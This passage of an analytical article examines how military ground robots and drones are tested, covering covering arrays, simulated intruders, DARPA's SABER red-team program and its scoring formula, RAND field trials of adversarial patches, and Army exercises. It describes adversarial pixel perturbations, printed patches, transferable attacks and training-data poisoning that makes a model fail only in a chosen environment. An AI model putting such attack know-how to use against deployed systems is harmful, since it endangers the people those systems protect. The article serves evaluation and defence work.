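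Once somebody has thought of a disguise, however, testing it takes few extra runs. Suppose the testers add a seventh factor with three levels: no disguise, foliage and a box. The number of combinations triples to 8,640, but the minimum for covering every pair is still 20 runs, because no pairing with the new factor has more combinations than the 20 for movement and distance. According to Lanus and Freeman, the number of runs grows only logarithmically with the number of factors. Planned coverage and live opponents are therefore more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. A day with eight Marines can reveal missing levels, which testers can then add to a covering array to learn in few runs whether, for example, a box also works at dusk, in rain and at 25 metres.

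### Too many states to sample

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) make a more radical criticism in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the American government, and wrote for the Pentagon office responsible for developmental testing, but the views were their own. They argue that an autonomous system's behaviour depends on its current inputs, the contents of its memory, its mission and the actions open to it. The possible combinations, which they call the state space, are so numerous that it is "impossible to ever test even a representative sample".

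Besides size, another problem is that traditional designs save runs by assuming that a system behaves reasonably smoothly between tested points, and a neural network may not. If a radio works at 0 and at 40 degrees, it will probably work at 20. But a detector might report a person at 50 metres and at 100 and miss the same person at 70 because a lamp post happens to line up with the outline. Sparrow and colleagues therefore doubt that design of experiments can guarantee adequate coverage of such a system. They also reject random sampling, arguing that nobody is likely to know how often each state will occur, "even in the absence of an adversary".

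The criticism does not apply to every machine with some autonomy. Sparrow and colleagues think established methods can test anti-lock brakes and similar systems, because these respond to a few simple measurements. The same might be true of a robot that compares one motion sensor's reading with a threshold, but it is not true of a detector that takes a million pixels as input.

Live trials sample the state space even more thinly than a designed experiment, so accepting the argument is not a reason to return to them. Sparrow and colleagues recommend combining software that searches the state space efficiently for problem areas, simulation to support the search, and instruments that record the system's internal decisions. Those records would let engineers distinguish a failure to perceive something from a failure to reason about it. The traffic-circle contest shows why they matter, since nobody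 outside DARPA can tell which part of the robot failed when the Marines got past it.

They compare the result to the way the military approves explosives. Before explosives are fielded, analysts have to establish that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below one in a million, or even one in ten million. Showing one in a million by testing alone would take about three million trials without an accident, so analysts combine knowledge of the chemistry and the design with a limited number of tests. Engineers understand explosives far better than they understand the insides of a neural network, so it may not yet be possible to give the same assurance for robots.

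### Simulated intruders

A simulated opponent can make thousands of attempts without tiring. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (Ward, Bott and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at the University of Bristol to attack teams of patrol robots. The robots move between points in a building. The intruder watches their positions, trains a small neural network from scratch to predict when a point will stay unvisited, and then makes a single attempt. The attempt succeeds if no robot reaches that point for a set time, between 30 seconds and three minutes.

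The researchers simulated four patrol strategies on three maps with teams of one to 12 robots, and recorded 50 hours of patrols for each combination, 3,000 hours in all. The learning intruder succeeded 60 per cent of the time when it had five minutes to watch and attack, and 76 per cent when it had an hour, compared with 52 per cent for an intruder that chose its place and moment at random. Larger teams defended better, but the learning intruder still succeeded in 44 per cent of its attempts against 12 robots.

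Choosing the next patrol point at random was the worst of the four strategies against the learning intruder, even though unpredictable patrols sound safer. The intruder beat these robots 74 per cent of the time by learning to exploit the large areas they left empty for long periods. This finding would have been hard to get from a few days with live opponents.

Ward and colleagues also tested the simulated learning intruder on 25 recordings, each 20 minutes long, of three real wheeled robots patrolling an office at random. When an intrusion required 90 undisturbed seconds, the learning intruder succeeded in 84 per cent of the recordings and the random intruder in 72 per cent, a difference of three recordings. When 30 seconds were enough, a crude intruder that struck as soon as a robot left a point succeeded every time and beat the learning one. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions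 from so little data.

The simulation's larger limitation is its rule that a robot always stops an intruder if it reaches the point in time. Ward and colleagues in effect assumed perfect perception, but the Marines in the traffic circle beat a robot that was looking in their direction. The simulation tests where the robots go, so it could not have revealed that a disguise like the fir tree would work. Ward and colleagues describe it as "no substitute for a true red-teaming" of a complete security system.

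### Predicting failures from edited images

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) focuses on perception. The researchers studied a robot arm at Google DeepMind that picks up objects from a table. A policy, the learned software that turns camera images into movements, controls the arm. The researchers wanted to predict which changes in the surroundings would make the policy fail, without running the arm under each change.

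The researchers began with ordinary pictures from the robot's cameras and had an image generator edit them, for example by adding a person near the table or turning the light blue. Another AI model discarded edits that did not match the instruction. The software then used the policy's internal representation to compare each remaining edited picture with the training pictures, and flagged it if it was too far from them. The share of flagged pictures served as the predicted failure rate. The researchers set the cut-off distance using the arm's known success rate of about 65 per cent under normal conditions.

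They checked the predictions with more than 500 trials on the real arm, covering 12 changes and two policies. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With about 20 real trials per change, chance alone could produce errors of roughly that size. The method correctly identified a danger that people might easily have missed. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65 to about 10 per cent, while a person standing nearby made little difference.

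The researchers also used the predictions to decide where to collect more data. They recorded about an hour of new demonstrations under each of the three changes predicted to hurt performance most, then trained the policy further. Its success rate under those changes rose two- to sevenfold, and it also improved under lighting and background changes for which they had collected no new data.

Of the recent automated methods, this one has the best check against real hardware, but it would need adapting before it could test a sentry. The red team chooses the changes at the start, so somebody has to think of the fir tree before the image generator can add it. A disguise may also make the prediction wrong, because the method treats unfamiliar pictures as dangerous, and a Marine behind branches may look to the detector like a familiar tree.

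### Large test sets for general models

*REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) used no hardware so that it could test at a larger scale. It tested 13 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 832 scenes from areas such as driving and robotic grasping. Each scene had 12 attacks, for a total of almost 130,000 tests. The attackers had no access to the models' internals and got one attempt per case.

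Without any attack, the models answered 32.9 per cent of the questions wrongly. Misleading instructions in the text of the question raised the error rate to 64.8 per cent on average, and the best of the attacks that subtly altered the image raised it to 54.6 per cent. An attack restricted to limited regions of the image, to make it more physically plausible, left the error rate practically unchanged at 33.0 per cent.

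That last result is the most relevant to a robot in the field, where an opponent can change his appearance but cannot adjust every pixel in the camera's image. It does not show that physical attacks are harmless, because Lou and colleagues tested only one such method, developed it on models other than the ones they attacked, and did not revise it after failures. A live red team can revise its attack and try again.

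The 13 models are general-purpose models rather than detectors built for robots, so their error rates do not transfer to a sentry. Each model was also tested only once on each altered scene, but a sentry has to recognise the same person in hundreds of slightly different images. To check whether it does so reliably, testers will have to repeat each of the 20 runs in the sentry plan with small variations.

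## The case for specialist red teams and DARPA's SABER program

The eight Marines in the traffic circle changed only how they moved and what they looked like. A better-equipped enemy could also jam a robot's sensors, corrupt its training data or break into the computers that run it. Supporters of specialist red teams argue that soldiers improvising for a day will try none of this, so a robot could pass their test and still be easy for such an enemy to beat.

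Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages DARPA's SABER program, has argued for this view in public. DARPA wants the two-year program to build a model red team for military AI and try it out on a ground vehicle, then on a drone. It has published detailed plans but no results.

### More to attack than the model

In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complains that work on the security of such systems has been "overly focused on the model". A robot's camera records its surroundings, and the recordings may go into a database that engineers use to train the next version of the model. They then send that version to the robot to interpret new images. An enemy who controls any part of this cycle can influence what the robot does. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian's (2025)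 slides for prospective bidders, marks eight points where an attacker could intervene, from the ground in front of the camera to the database.

SABER's red team may use four kinds of attack. Physical attacks change the surroundings, as the Marines did. Adversarial AI attacks use inputs calculated to make a model err. Cyber attacks go through computers and networks, and electronic warfare disrupts sensors with radio waves or other emissions. One kind of attack can support another. DARPA's call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), gives the example of a cyber intruder who steals a copy of the model and uses it to improve a later attack. According to Bastian's slides, nobody has yet combined all four kinds to test a military system.

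The solicitation also describes an attack that a squad of Marines would not find. An intruder corrupts the training data so that the model fails in one environment while "still performing well on test ranges". Ordinary testing would give the military false confidence, because the robot would do well in every trial and fail only in the environment the intruder had chosen.

Drones illustrate another reason to test the AI itself. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so engineers are adding AI that lets the drone finish its mission alone. Jamming then achieves less, so the enemy has more reason to attack the AI.

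The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the Air Force, recommends adding attacks on the AI component to ordinary cybersecurity testing. It also calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, "probably most", adversarial attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says that cyber attacks on the AI are often more practical than mathematically calculated ones for an attacker who already has access to the computers. This evidence supports using specialists but suggests that a red team may need skilled hackers more than AI researchers.

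### From a cardboard box to a calculated pattern

Unlike the Marines' tricks, an engineered attack requires a computer and starts with a model. Software calculates how the model's score for "person" would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker, then shifts every pixel in the direction that lowers the score. Each shift can be too small for a human to notice. In a simplified example, if 1,000 pixels each lower the score by 0.0005, the total reduction is 0.5. A score of 0.9 drops to 0.4, and a robot with a threshold of 0.5 ignores the person.

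To calculate the shifts exactly, the attacker needs a copy of the detector. Without one, the attacker can train a similar model, design the attack against that, and hope that it also works on the robot. If it does, researchers say that the attack "transfers".

An enemy in the field usually can't edit the robot's images, so the common substitute is an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern placed in view of the camera. The camera captures the patch from changing distances and angles, in whatever light there is, and may miss the detail the attack depends on.

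DARPA concedes that this is a serious difficulty. In most earlier research, the attackers fully controlled the input and had full access to the model. The solicitation therefore describes the results as "a large upper bound" on what such attacks can achieve, and leaves open whether attacks will reach that bound in practice.

The admission is a good argument for a field trial, because somebody has to measure how far the attacks fall short. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because it covers only methods that researchers have tried, mostly one at a time, and a combination could do more damage than any single method. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian says that researchers have not fully explored how an adversary could combine attacks "to cause real harm on the battlefield".

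Improvised and engineered deception also fail in different ways. A moving box is conspicuous to people but works at any distance. A patch might pass for a sticker or worn paint, but it may stop working if the robot moves 20 metres further away. A trial with only one type of deception gives testers little evidence of how the robot would cope with the other.

### How the exercises work

DARPA has divided the participants into three technical teams. In the first, several contractors develop attack methods and another combines them into a single toolkit. The second, the blue team, supplies the robots and consists of developers already working for DARPA or other parts of the government. The third, a government team that may include national laboratories and other research centres, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks with the contractors' tools and evaluates the results. This team therefore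 evaluates its own work, and DARPA has not announced any outside evaluator.

SABER includes two nine-month exercises. In the first, a ground vehicle drives itself across terrain to a goal, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, drones fly missions such as reconnaissance or strikes, and the red team tries to reduce their success rate. Each exercise has four experiments of about a week each, in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The red team starts with existing tools to establish a baseline and adds the contractors' tools in the later experiments. DARPA expects the resulting methods to apply to new systems as well.

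DARPA has not named the ground vehicle. One bidder assumed in a question that it came from RACER, DARPA's program for autonomous off-road driving, and DARPA answered without correcting the name. RACER finished its final tests by January 2026, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026), so a RACER vehicle would have been ready in time.

The rules require every attack to work through the AI. The red team may alter the model so that the vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly. This keeps the exercise focused on weaknesses specific to AI, but it cannot show whether AI is the weakest part of the robot, since the red team may not try easier attacks that bypass the AI.

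Average speed is easy to measure but a poor guide to safety. The red team would get credit for making the vehicle stop for imaginary obstacles, which would lower its speed, but perhaps not for making it fail to detect a person in its path, which might not change its speed at all. Bastian's slides list overall vehicle safety among the things an attack could affect, but speed is the main measure.

SABER also excludes defensive work. DARPA told a bidder that it was interested in assessing vulnerabilities and "not interested in defense", though the red team will give the blue team feedback. Excluding defensive work makes the results easier to interpret, because if the developers kept repairing the robot between experiments, nobody could tell whether a change in the score came from better attacks or from the repairs. DARPA has not said whether it will freeze the robots' software for the nine months.

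In the longer term, Bastian wants a routine process like the Pentagon's existing one for cybersecurity, where testers first work with developers to find weaknesses and later attack as an enemy would. According to his slides, AI still lacks the tools, procedures, testing ground and guidelines for certifying red teams. He also proposes software that would use information about a system to recommend attacks to the testers.

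### What the red team knows

In its solicitation, DARPA did not promise the red team passwords, a ready-made way into the sensors or an advance copy of the model. It later told bidders that it would provide general information about each robot and would try white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access in each exercise. DARPA listed the last two separately without defining the difference. The bidder who had asked about access levels called the most restricted one "no box".

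Comparing red-team results at different levels of access can show which defence is worth paying for. Guarding the robot's model gives some protection if attacks succeed only when the red team has a copy of it, but little if they succeed just as often without one.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) ran a small experiment of this kind on a computer. They trained a model to sort tiny pictures into ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships, and it classified 73 per cent correctly. They then attacked it, varying how much the attacker knew across five levels.

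| What the attacker knew | Pictures classified correctly under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would get 10 per cent right. Even the least informed attacker removed most of the model's accuracy, and one with complete knowledge lowered it by only another ten percentage points.

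The conditions favoured the attackers. They could alter every pixel, and the pictures were so alike that a model trained without the original data probably still closely resembled the target. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the uninformed attacker's training pictures to make them less similar, the target's accuracy under attack rose from 18 to 20 per cent. An enemy copying a military detector would have to collect and label its own images of military equipment, probably from different sensors, so the gap between attackers with different levels of access could be much wider for a real robot. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment on models in use.

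### How DARPA scores an attack

DARPA combines the damage an attack does with its time and cost in one score, which it calls AI red team effectiveness, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1/(θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

*P* is the robot's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. If a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and an attack slows it to 14, *P* is 0.7. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, both converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The three θ values are weights that add up to one and reflect how much each part matters. Since the sum is in the denominator, the score rises when the robot performs worse or when the attack becomes quicker or cheaper.

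The targets are 10 per cent above the baseline in month 3, 20 per cent in month 6 and 40 per cent in month 9. DARPA has not published the weights, and it will choose the scales for time and cost after the baseline experiment. The following example uses invented weights of 0.6 for performance and 0.2 each for time and cost.

| Case | *P* | *T* | *C* | Weighted sum | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
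| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.61 | |
| The attack does more damage | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 2.27 | +41% |
| The attack gets quicker and cheaper | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 2.27 | +41% |
| The red team does nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.67 | +3% |

The red team can meet the final target either by slowing the vehicle from 14 to 8 kilometres an hour or by doing the same damage as before with a tenth of the time and money. The score alone does not show whether the robot has become much easier to disrupt or the red team has become more efficient.

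Including time and cost makes sense because an attack that takes an afternoon and costs $50 is more dangerous than one with the same effect that takes six months and costs $5 million, since far more enemies can use it. DARPA says it designed the score to bring out a range of trade-offs rather than one best attack, but it would have to publish *P*, *T* and *C* separately to make those trade-offs visible.

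The last row of the table shows a problem with the weights. Doing nothing takes no time or money and leaves the robot's performance unchanged, so it always scores 1/θP, here 1.67. With these weights, the baseline attack scores lower, even though it slows the vehicle by 30 per cent. DARPA can avoid this result by giving performance a larger weight or choosing different scales.

The slides and the solicitation also differ on how to calculate *P* for the drones. Suppose drones complete 80 per cent of their missions normally and 40 per cent under attack. The solicitation divides performance under attack by normal performance, which gives 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The slides use the mission failure rate under attack as the numerator, which gives 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If the red team stopped every mission, *P* in the slides' version would rise to 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the score would go down. The slides' version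 is probably a slip, because the same slide elsewhere defines the numerator as the robot's performance under attack, and the solicitation limits *P* to values between zero and one.

A more serious complication is that the score depends on how much inside knowledge the attacker has. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, *P* would be 18/73, or about 0.25, for an attacker with no inside knowledge, and 8/73, or about 0.11, for one with complete knowledge. With the weights above, and with *T* and *C* both at 0.5, the fully informed attacker scores 31 per cent higher. If DARPA gave the red team more inside knowledge in month 6 than in month 1, the team could exceed the 20 per cent target without any new tools. Scores are therefore comparable only between experiments in which attackers have the same level of inside knowledge.

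Bastian's hypothesis is that a red team with the latest tools can assess a robot more effectively than a team without them. But practice also improves a team's results. The government team that sets the baseline also carries out the later attacks, and by month 9 it will have spent three earlier experiments learning how this particular robot behaves. A second team with the same practice but only the old tools would separate the effect of the new tools from that of practice, but DARPA's public plans do not include one.

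### Contracts and timetable

DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the earliest known contracts began on 1 February 2026. BAE Systems received $3,888,370, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the federal award notice. Lockheed Martin received $4,699,075, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026). DARPA received 51 bids, according to HigherGov's record of the BAE contract, *HR001126CE030* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. It is developing attacks that work in the physical world with Scientific Systems Company and will take part in field tests.

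The three contracts total about $12.6 million. *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, March 2026) noted that DARPA might award more. Its headline is misleading because the companies' job is to develop attacks.

Both February contracts run until 31 January 2028, matching the 24 months DARPA planned for the program. If month 1 was February 2026, the schedule is as follows.

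| Program months | Dates | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | February–May 2026 | Preparation |
| 5–13 | June 2026–February 2027 | Ground vehicle, with experiments in June, August, November and February |
| 14–22 | March–November 2027 | Drones, with experiments in March, May, August and November |
| 23–24 | December 2027–January 2028 | Final reports |

On this schedule, the ground exercise is under way and three of its four experiments should have taken place by early December 2026. DARPA has not confirmed these dates or published any scores. It may never publish the scores in full, because everyone at the exercises needs a security clearance and DARPA must approve any publication in advance.

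### RAND's doubts about engineered attacks

Zhang and colleagues had already concluded that attacks engineered to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, and that most are infeasible in practice. They considered a scenario in which an American force used cameras, radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable asset that the enemy was trying to hide.

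For the camera part, the researchers took a jeep to a site with high desert and dense foliage. A professional photographer filmed it by drone from up to 400 feet, with and without printed patches on the jeep and along its route. The researchers had designed the patches with complete knowledge of the three detectors they were trying to fool. Adding patches digitally to existing images had cut detection rates to nearly zero. In the field, the patches sometimes confused the detectors, for example by making one jeep look like two objects, but the effect disappeared when the drone rose above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

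The digital and field tests are hard to compare directly. The digital test used images from the detectors' own training collections, while the field test used new footage of a jeep, for which none of the detectors had a specific class. One detector often mistook the jeep for a building even without a patch. The study also gives no detection rates for the field test, so nobody can calculate how much of the digital effect remained in the field.

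The effect of distance is easier to accept, because a camera cannot respond to detail it does not record. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a pattern might have to be at least as large as a football field to hide something from a distant aircraft, and no vehicle could carry one that size. But SABER's ground vehicle and the hypothetical sentry have to recognise things a few tens of metres away. The RAND patches still had some effect at 100 feet (30 metres), so the study gives much less reason for confidence in ground robots than in aerial surveillance.

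Zhang and colleagues also calculated that, at 30 images a second, a patch that worked in 99 per cent of video images would still let the detector see the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. They state that this assumes errors in different images are independent, which is as unlikely for a patch as for a walker's outline. An attacker who needs only ten seconds to cross a road might go undetected for that long while the angle suits the patch.

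RAND's results on intercepted speech come closest to a direct comparison of improvised and engineered deception. Software identified the speaker correctly in 82 per cent of recordings. An engineered attack reduced this to 70 per cent, but adding static reduced it to 56 per cent, and another simple way of degrading the recording reduced it to 32 per cent. The engineered attack was at a disadvantage because its inventors had built it to fool transcription software, not software that identifies speakers. Even so, an enemy would have little reason to use an elaborate method when a simple one did more damage.

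The radar experiment gave a similar result. Simulated reflectors on top of vehicles cut a detector's score on a standard accuracy measure from 57 to 32 per cent, but retraining brought it back to 56 per cent. The reflectors would also have shown up as bright spots, drawing attention to the vehicles they were meant to hide.

Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of sensor, since a printed pattern that fools a camera will not fool a radar. DARPA accepts the point and has told bidders that the red team must consider attacks on multiple sensors. But extra sensors help only if the software combines them well. The RAND study describes a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, even though it had cameras, radar and lidar and nobody was trying to deceive it. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car changed its classification of the pedestrian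 at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement.

RAND and DARPA disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both think laboratory results exaggerate what attacks can do in the field. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the attacks' inventors had reported only the best examples. They also recommended that the Pentagon test attacks in simulation or physically to see which ones matter, which is close to SABER's purpose.

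The RAND study's more comforting conclusion covers a narrower threat, because the study excluded decoys and any attack that enters through a computer network. It reasoned that an enemy inside the network could do worse things than fool a detector. That is often true, but such an enemy might prefer a robot that appears to work and then fails at a chosen moment. SABER includes this kind of attack, and the RAND study offers no evidence about whether it would succeed.

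The study is also four years old. It warned that attacks were improving quickly, and cited one on speaker recognition that needed no inside knowledge of the system and succeeded in 70 to 100 per cent of over-the-air tests. Those tests took place in quiet rooms, so they too may overstate how well the attack would work in combat.

### Which opponent to imitate

A red team should imitate the enemies a robot is likely to meet, whose capabilities will vary. Guerrillas watching a checkpoint may have only a week to prepare and a box and some branches to work with. A state can buy or capture a robot, copy its software and employ specialists for years. The resulting attack may work on every robot with the same software, which would spread the cost of developing it. If that cost were $12.6 million, the total of SABER's three known contracts, and the attack worked on 1,000 robots, it would come to $12,600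 per robot.

Specialists are therefore most useful for testing robots that the military will buy in large numbers, keep for years and send against a capable state. Even then, soldiers should test the robots first, because any enemy can try the same tactics they do, and a robot that cannot detect a man in a box is not ready for a more expensive test by specialists.

The Marines would have scored very well on DARPA's formula. The robot reported none of the eight, so *P* would be zero as long as it could normally detect at least some people walking up. If *T* and *C* were each 0.05 for the box and the fir tree, the weighted sum with the earlier weights would be 0.02 and the score would be 50, about 22 times the score that meets the 40 per cent target in the example. Slowing a vehicle is a different task from getting past a sentry, so this score does not predict how Marines would do in SABER.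 DARPA could find out by giving a squad without special tools one day of each week-long experiment and scoring it the same way.

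## The case for learning from exercises and combat

SABER will spend two years on a ground vehicle and then drones. Supporters of early fielding think armies cannot wait that long for each new robot. They would give robots to units while the designs are still changing, let soldiers use them against opponents who are trying to win, and fix whatever goes wrong.

One of the clearest advocates is Major Cory Wallace, who led the US Army's work on requirements for a robotic combat vehicle. In *It's Not Human*, a June 2022 Army article by Aliotta, Wallace called prototypes interesting but said "they are meaningless until we give them to Soldiers" to use in mud and rain. Wallace, who did not oppose testing, wanted the soldiers who would use the robot to judge it in the worst conditions the Army could find, and the Army to keep changing it until the soldiers were satisfied.

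### Why not wait for a trial

The Army's schedule leaves little room for long trials. In October 2026 it announced a new command for autonomous systems. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command will give priority to robots for reconnaissance, breaching and other tasks, which the Army wants to buy and field by fiscal 2028. Demonstrations also provide some of the information a test would. The U.S. Army's *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* describes contracts for self-driving software that companies were to demonstrate on military vehicles in May 2026, partly so the Army could learn how reliable commercial autonomy is.

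Early failures also do less harm when the vehicle is a robot, because it has no crew to injure and can cost less to replace. Joint Base San Antonio has described an uncrewed off-road vehicle called ULTRA that carries 1,000 pounds and costs less than a tenth as much as a crewed combat vehicle.

Soldiers notice things that engineers miss. Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, wants drones that a young soldier can operate after 48 hours without sleep, as DefenseScoop reported in *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach*. A developer's test with rested engineers would not show whether a drone meets that standard. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, supported part of this argument in December 2025, when it recommended that the Pentagon's test policies require continuing input from users and repeated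 rounds of testing. But it also wanted testers involved earlier, whereas some advocates of speed want less testing.

The last reason is that a real enemy has months, its own engineers and its own lives at stake, while a red team plays the enemy for a few days under rules that keep everyone safe. In peacetime, the closest substitute is the opposing force at an army training centre, whose soldiers live there, know the ground and fight one visiting unit after another.

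### Project Origin in Germany

In June 2022, the Army gave robots to such a force, the 1st Battalion of the 4th Infantry Regiment, at the Army's training centre in Hohenfels, Germany. The robots were experimental uncrewed vehicles from a program called Project Origin, and could carry anti-tank missiles, a smoke generator, a tethered drone and electronic warfare equipment. The battalion faced visiting troops, mainly from the US 3rd Infantry Division, with others from 12 other NATO countries. According to Aliotta, the visitors also had robots, but theirs were supply trucks.

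At one point the opposing force was moving troops by helicopter, and the visitors' Apache attack helicopters could have intercepted them. The Apaches were at a refuelling point well behind the visitors' front line. An Origin vehicle got there unnoticed, and its operators took the opportunity to cover the whole site in smoke. The Apaches could not take off until the smoke cleared, and the air assault went ahead.

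In earlier exercises the vehicles had mostly fought at the front line. In Germany they went around it to disrupt command posts and supplies, the program's manager, Todd Willert, explained in Breaking Defense's *Army’s robotic vehicle slipped behind ‘enemy’ lines in European exercise*. Willert best remembered a visiting soldier yelling, "I am attacking it, but it's not human."

Afterwards the Origin team picked out the moments when the robots had done best and looked for ways the visitors could have won. Wallace wanted a doctrine for fighting against robots because other countries were building them too. Willert said a unit can attack the vehicle, the operator, or the radio link between them. The enemy can replace the vehicle but not the operator.

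Willert's list omits perception, probably because people were doing most of it. Trevithick (2021), in *‘Enemy’ Unmanned Ground Vehicles Are Now Facing-Off Against Army Soldiers In Training*, reports that when the same program lent two vehicles to the opposing force at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in 2021, humans directly controlled the weapons and sensors, and the vehicles could do little on their own beyond driving to a chosen point. If that was still true in Germany, a soldier under a cardboard box would have had to fool a person watching a screen, and the visitors could have fought very well without testing a detector.

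Studying the robots' successes helps an army prepare for tactics that an enemy will probably copy, but studying only successes would miss the countermeasures that already work. If the visitors had destroyed four vehicles with the same kind of ambush, for example, that would have been the most useful lesson of the exercise. Neither Aliotta nor Breaking Defense reports how many vehicles the visitors found, stopped or destroyed.

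The team concluded that it learned more in two weeks of such an exercise than in a year of smaller experiments. It published no count of faults or design changes to support this, but the claim is plausible because few engineering tests run a vehicle as hard among people who don't care whether it survives. At Fort Polk, the opposing force used the robots to block a road junction for 36 hours, and Wallace said the exercise "stressed the systems to their breaking points".

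Project Origin's managers used exercises to learn how to fight with robots, but they tested autonomous driving separately. Willert's team was completing hundreds of miles of autonomy runs "to see where our warts are", which was closer to an ordinary engineering test.

### American ground robots in 2026

More recent robots perceive more on their own. In November 2025, soldiers playing the enemy at the National Training Center in California sent vehicles from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving program, on long reconnaissance missions. Stuart Young, who managed the program, said in DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) that such robots could replace scouts who go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory. A sergeant in the unit said the system was working very well for what the unit needed. DARPA did not say how many opposing positions the vehicles passed without reporting them.

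In April 2026, Bell's brigade used robots at Fort Polk to break through a fortified line, one of the most dangerous jobs in infantry combat. Attack drones hit bunkers and machine-gun positions, other drones targeted jammers or dropped smoke, and two ground robots carried explosives forward to clear mines and wire. The riflemen waited in reserve until the way was open. Bell told DefenseScoop that the breach took 35 drones and a little over 100 pounds of explosive, and that every target was hit.

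In Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots in lieu of humans*, Bell also described what went wrong. The ground robots needed to be more robust so that they would not get stuck on rough terrain. Each drone in the breach needed its own operator, and an attempt elsewhere in the exercise to have one soldier fly three "didn't work that well". These findings about mobility and control are useful, and a specialist red team working on camera images would have had no reason to look for them. But with one operator per drone, the brigade was mostly relying on human eyes, and neither article mentions defenders who tried to hide from the robots' software or mislead it.

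The Fort Knox demonstration of 15 October 2026 depended much more on machine perception. According to *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026), satellite images guided one of four RACER vehicles up a hill in Kentucky, where it spotted a possible target and stopped. Two others moved up to support it, and a simulated rocket strike hit a target about 300 yards away. U.S. European Command had asked for the experiment to learn whether robots could find enemy forces ahead of its troops.

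A human had to approve any attack. In *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權*, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reports that, according to Jason Gregory of DARPA, the vehicles send everything they detect to an operator, who decides what to do. This is a reasonable safeguard against false alarms. It does much less about missed detections, because the operator can only review what the vehicles report, which would not include a well-hidden enemy.

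The published accounts describe one detection. If that was the only attempt, it is very weak statistical evidence. One detection in one attempt shows only that the rate is at least 5 per cent, by the same calculation that requires 29 detections in a row to show a rate of at least 90 per cent. The satellite images also showed roughly where to look, so the vehicle's task was easier than searching 15 kilometres of unknown country. 商傳媒 reported that DARPA planned a further test in December to gather soldiers' feedback.

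GroundBreaker 1 was to bring commercial ground robots to Camp Grafton, North Dakota, in mid-October 2026. Service members would operate them in "realistic field conditions" and comment on their usability and effectiveness, according to Harper (2026), in *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*. Companies that did well could then bid for a prototype contract. The call to industry, which Soldier Systems Daily reproduced in *DoW Drone OTA Consortium Seeks Candidate Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, listed perimeter security as a possible mission. This is the job of the hypothetical sentry at the road junction, and it largely means detecting people who don't want to be detected. Yet the call did not ask companies to show that their robots could detect an intruder. Its minimum requirements were all-terrain mobility, software that works with military networks, and obstacle avoidance,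 which could be manual.

| Event | People assigned to defeat the robots' perception | Scores for failures | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Polk, April | No mention of any | No mention of any | The commander's verdict and counts of drones and explosives |
| Fort Knox, October | No mention of any | No mention of any | A description of one run |
| GroundBreaker 1, October | None in the published plans | Users' feedback, with no published scoring method | Plans only |

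The military may have kept detailed records of all three events, and it has good reasons not to publicize a robot's blind spots. But the Pentagon published the scores online from a drone competition that began at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February 2026, in which soldiers evaluated aircraft from more than two dozen companies. The winner, Skycutter, scored 99.3 points, about 12 more than the runner-up, according to UAS Vision's *British Company Tops Leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program*. The Pentagon could publish a similar overall score for ground robots without revealing which disguise had beaten them.

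An exercise could also include a one-day live adversarial trial, in which a squad from the opposing force tries to get past the robots' detectors while an observer records where each person is and what the robots report.

### Ukraine and the time to repair a fault

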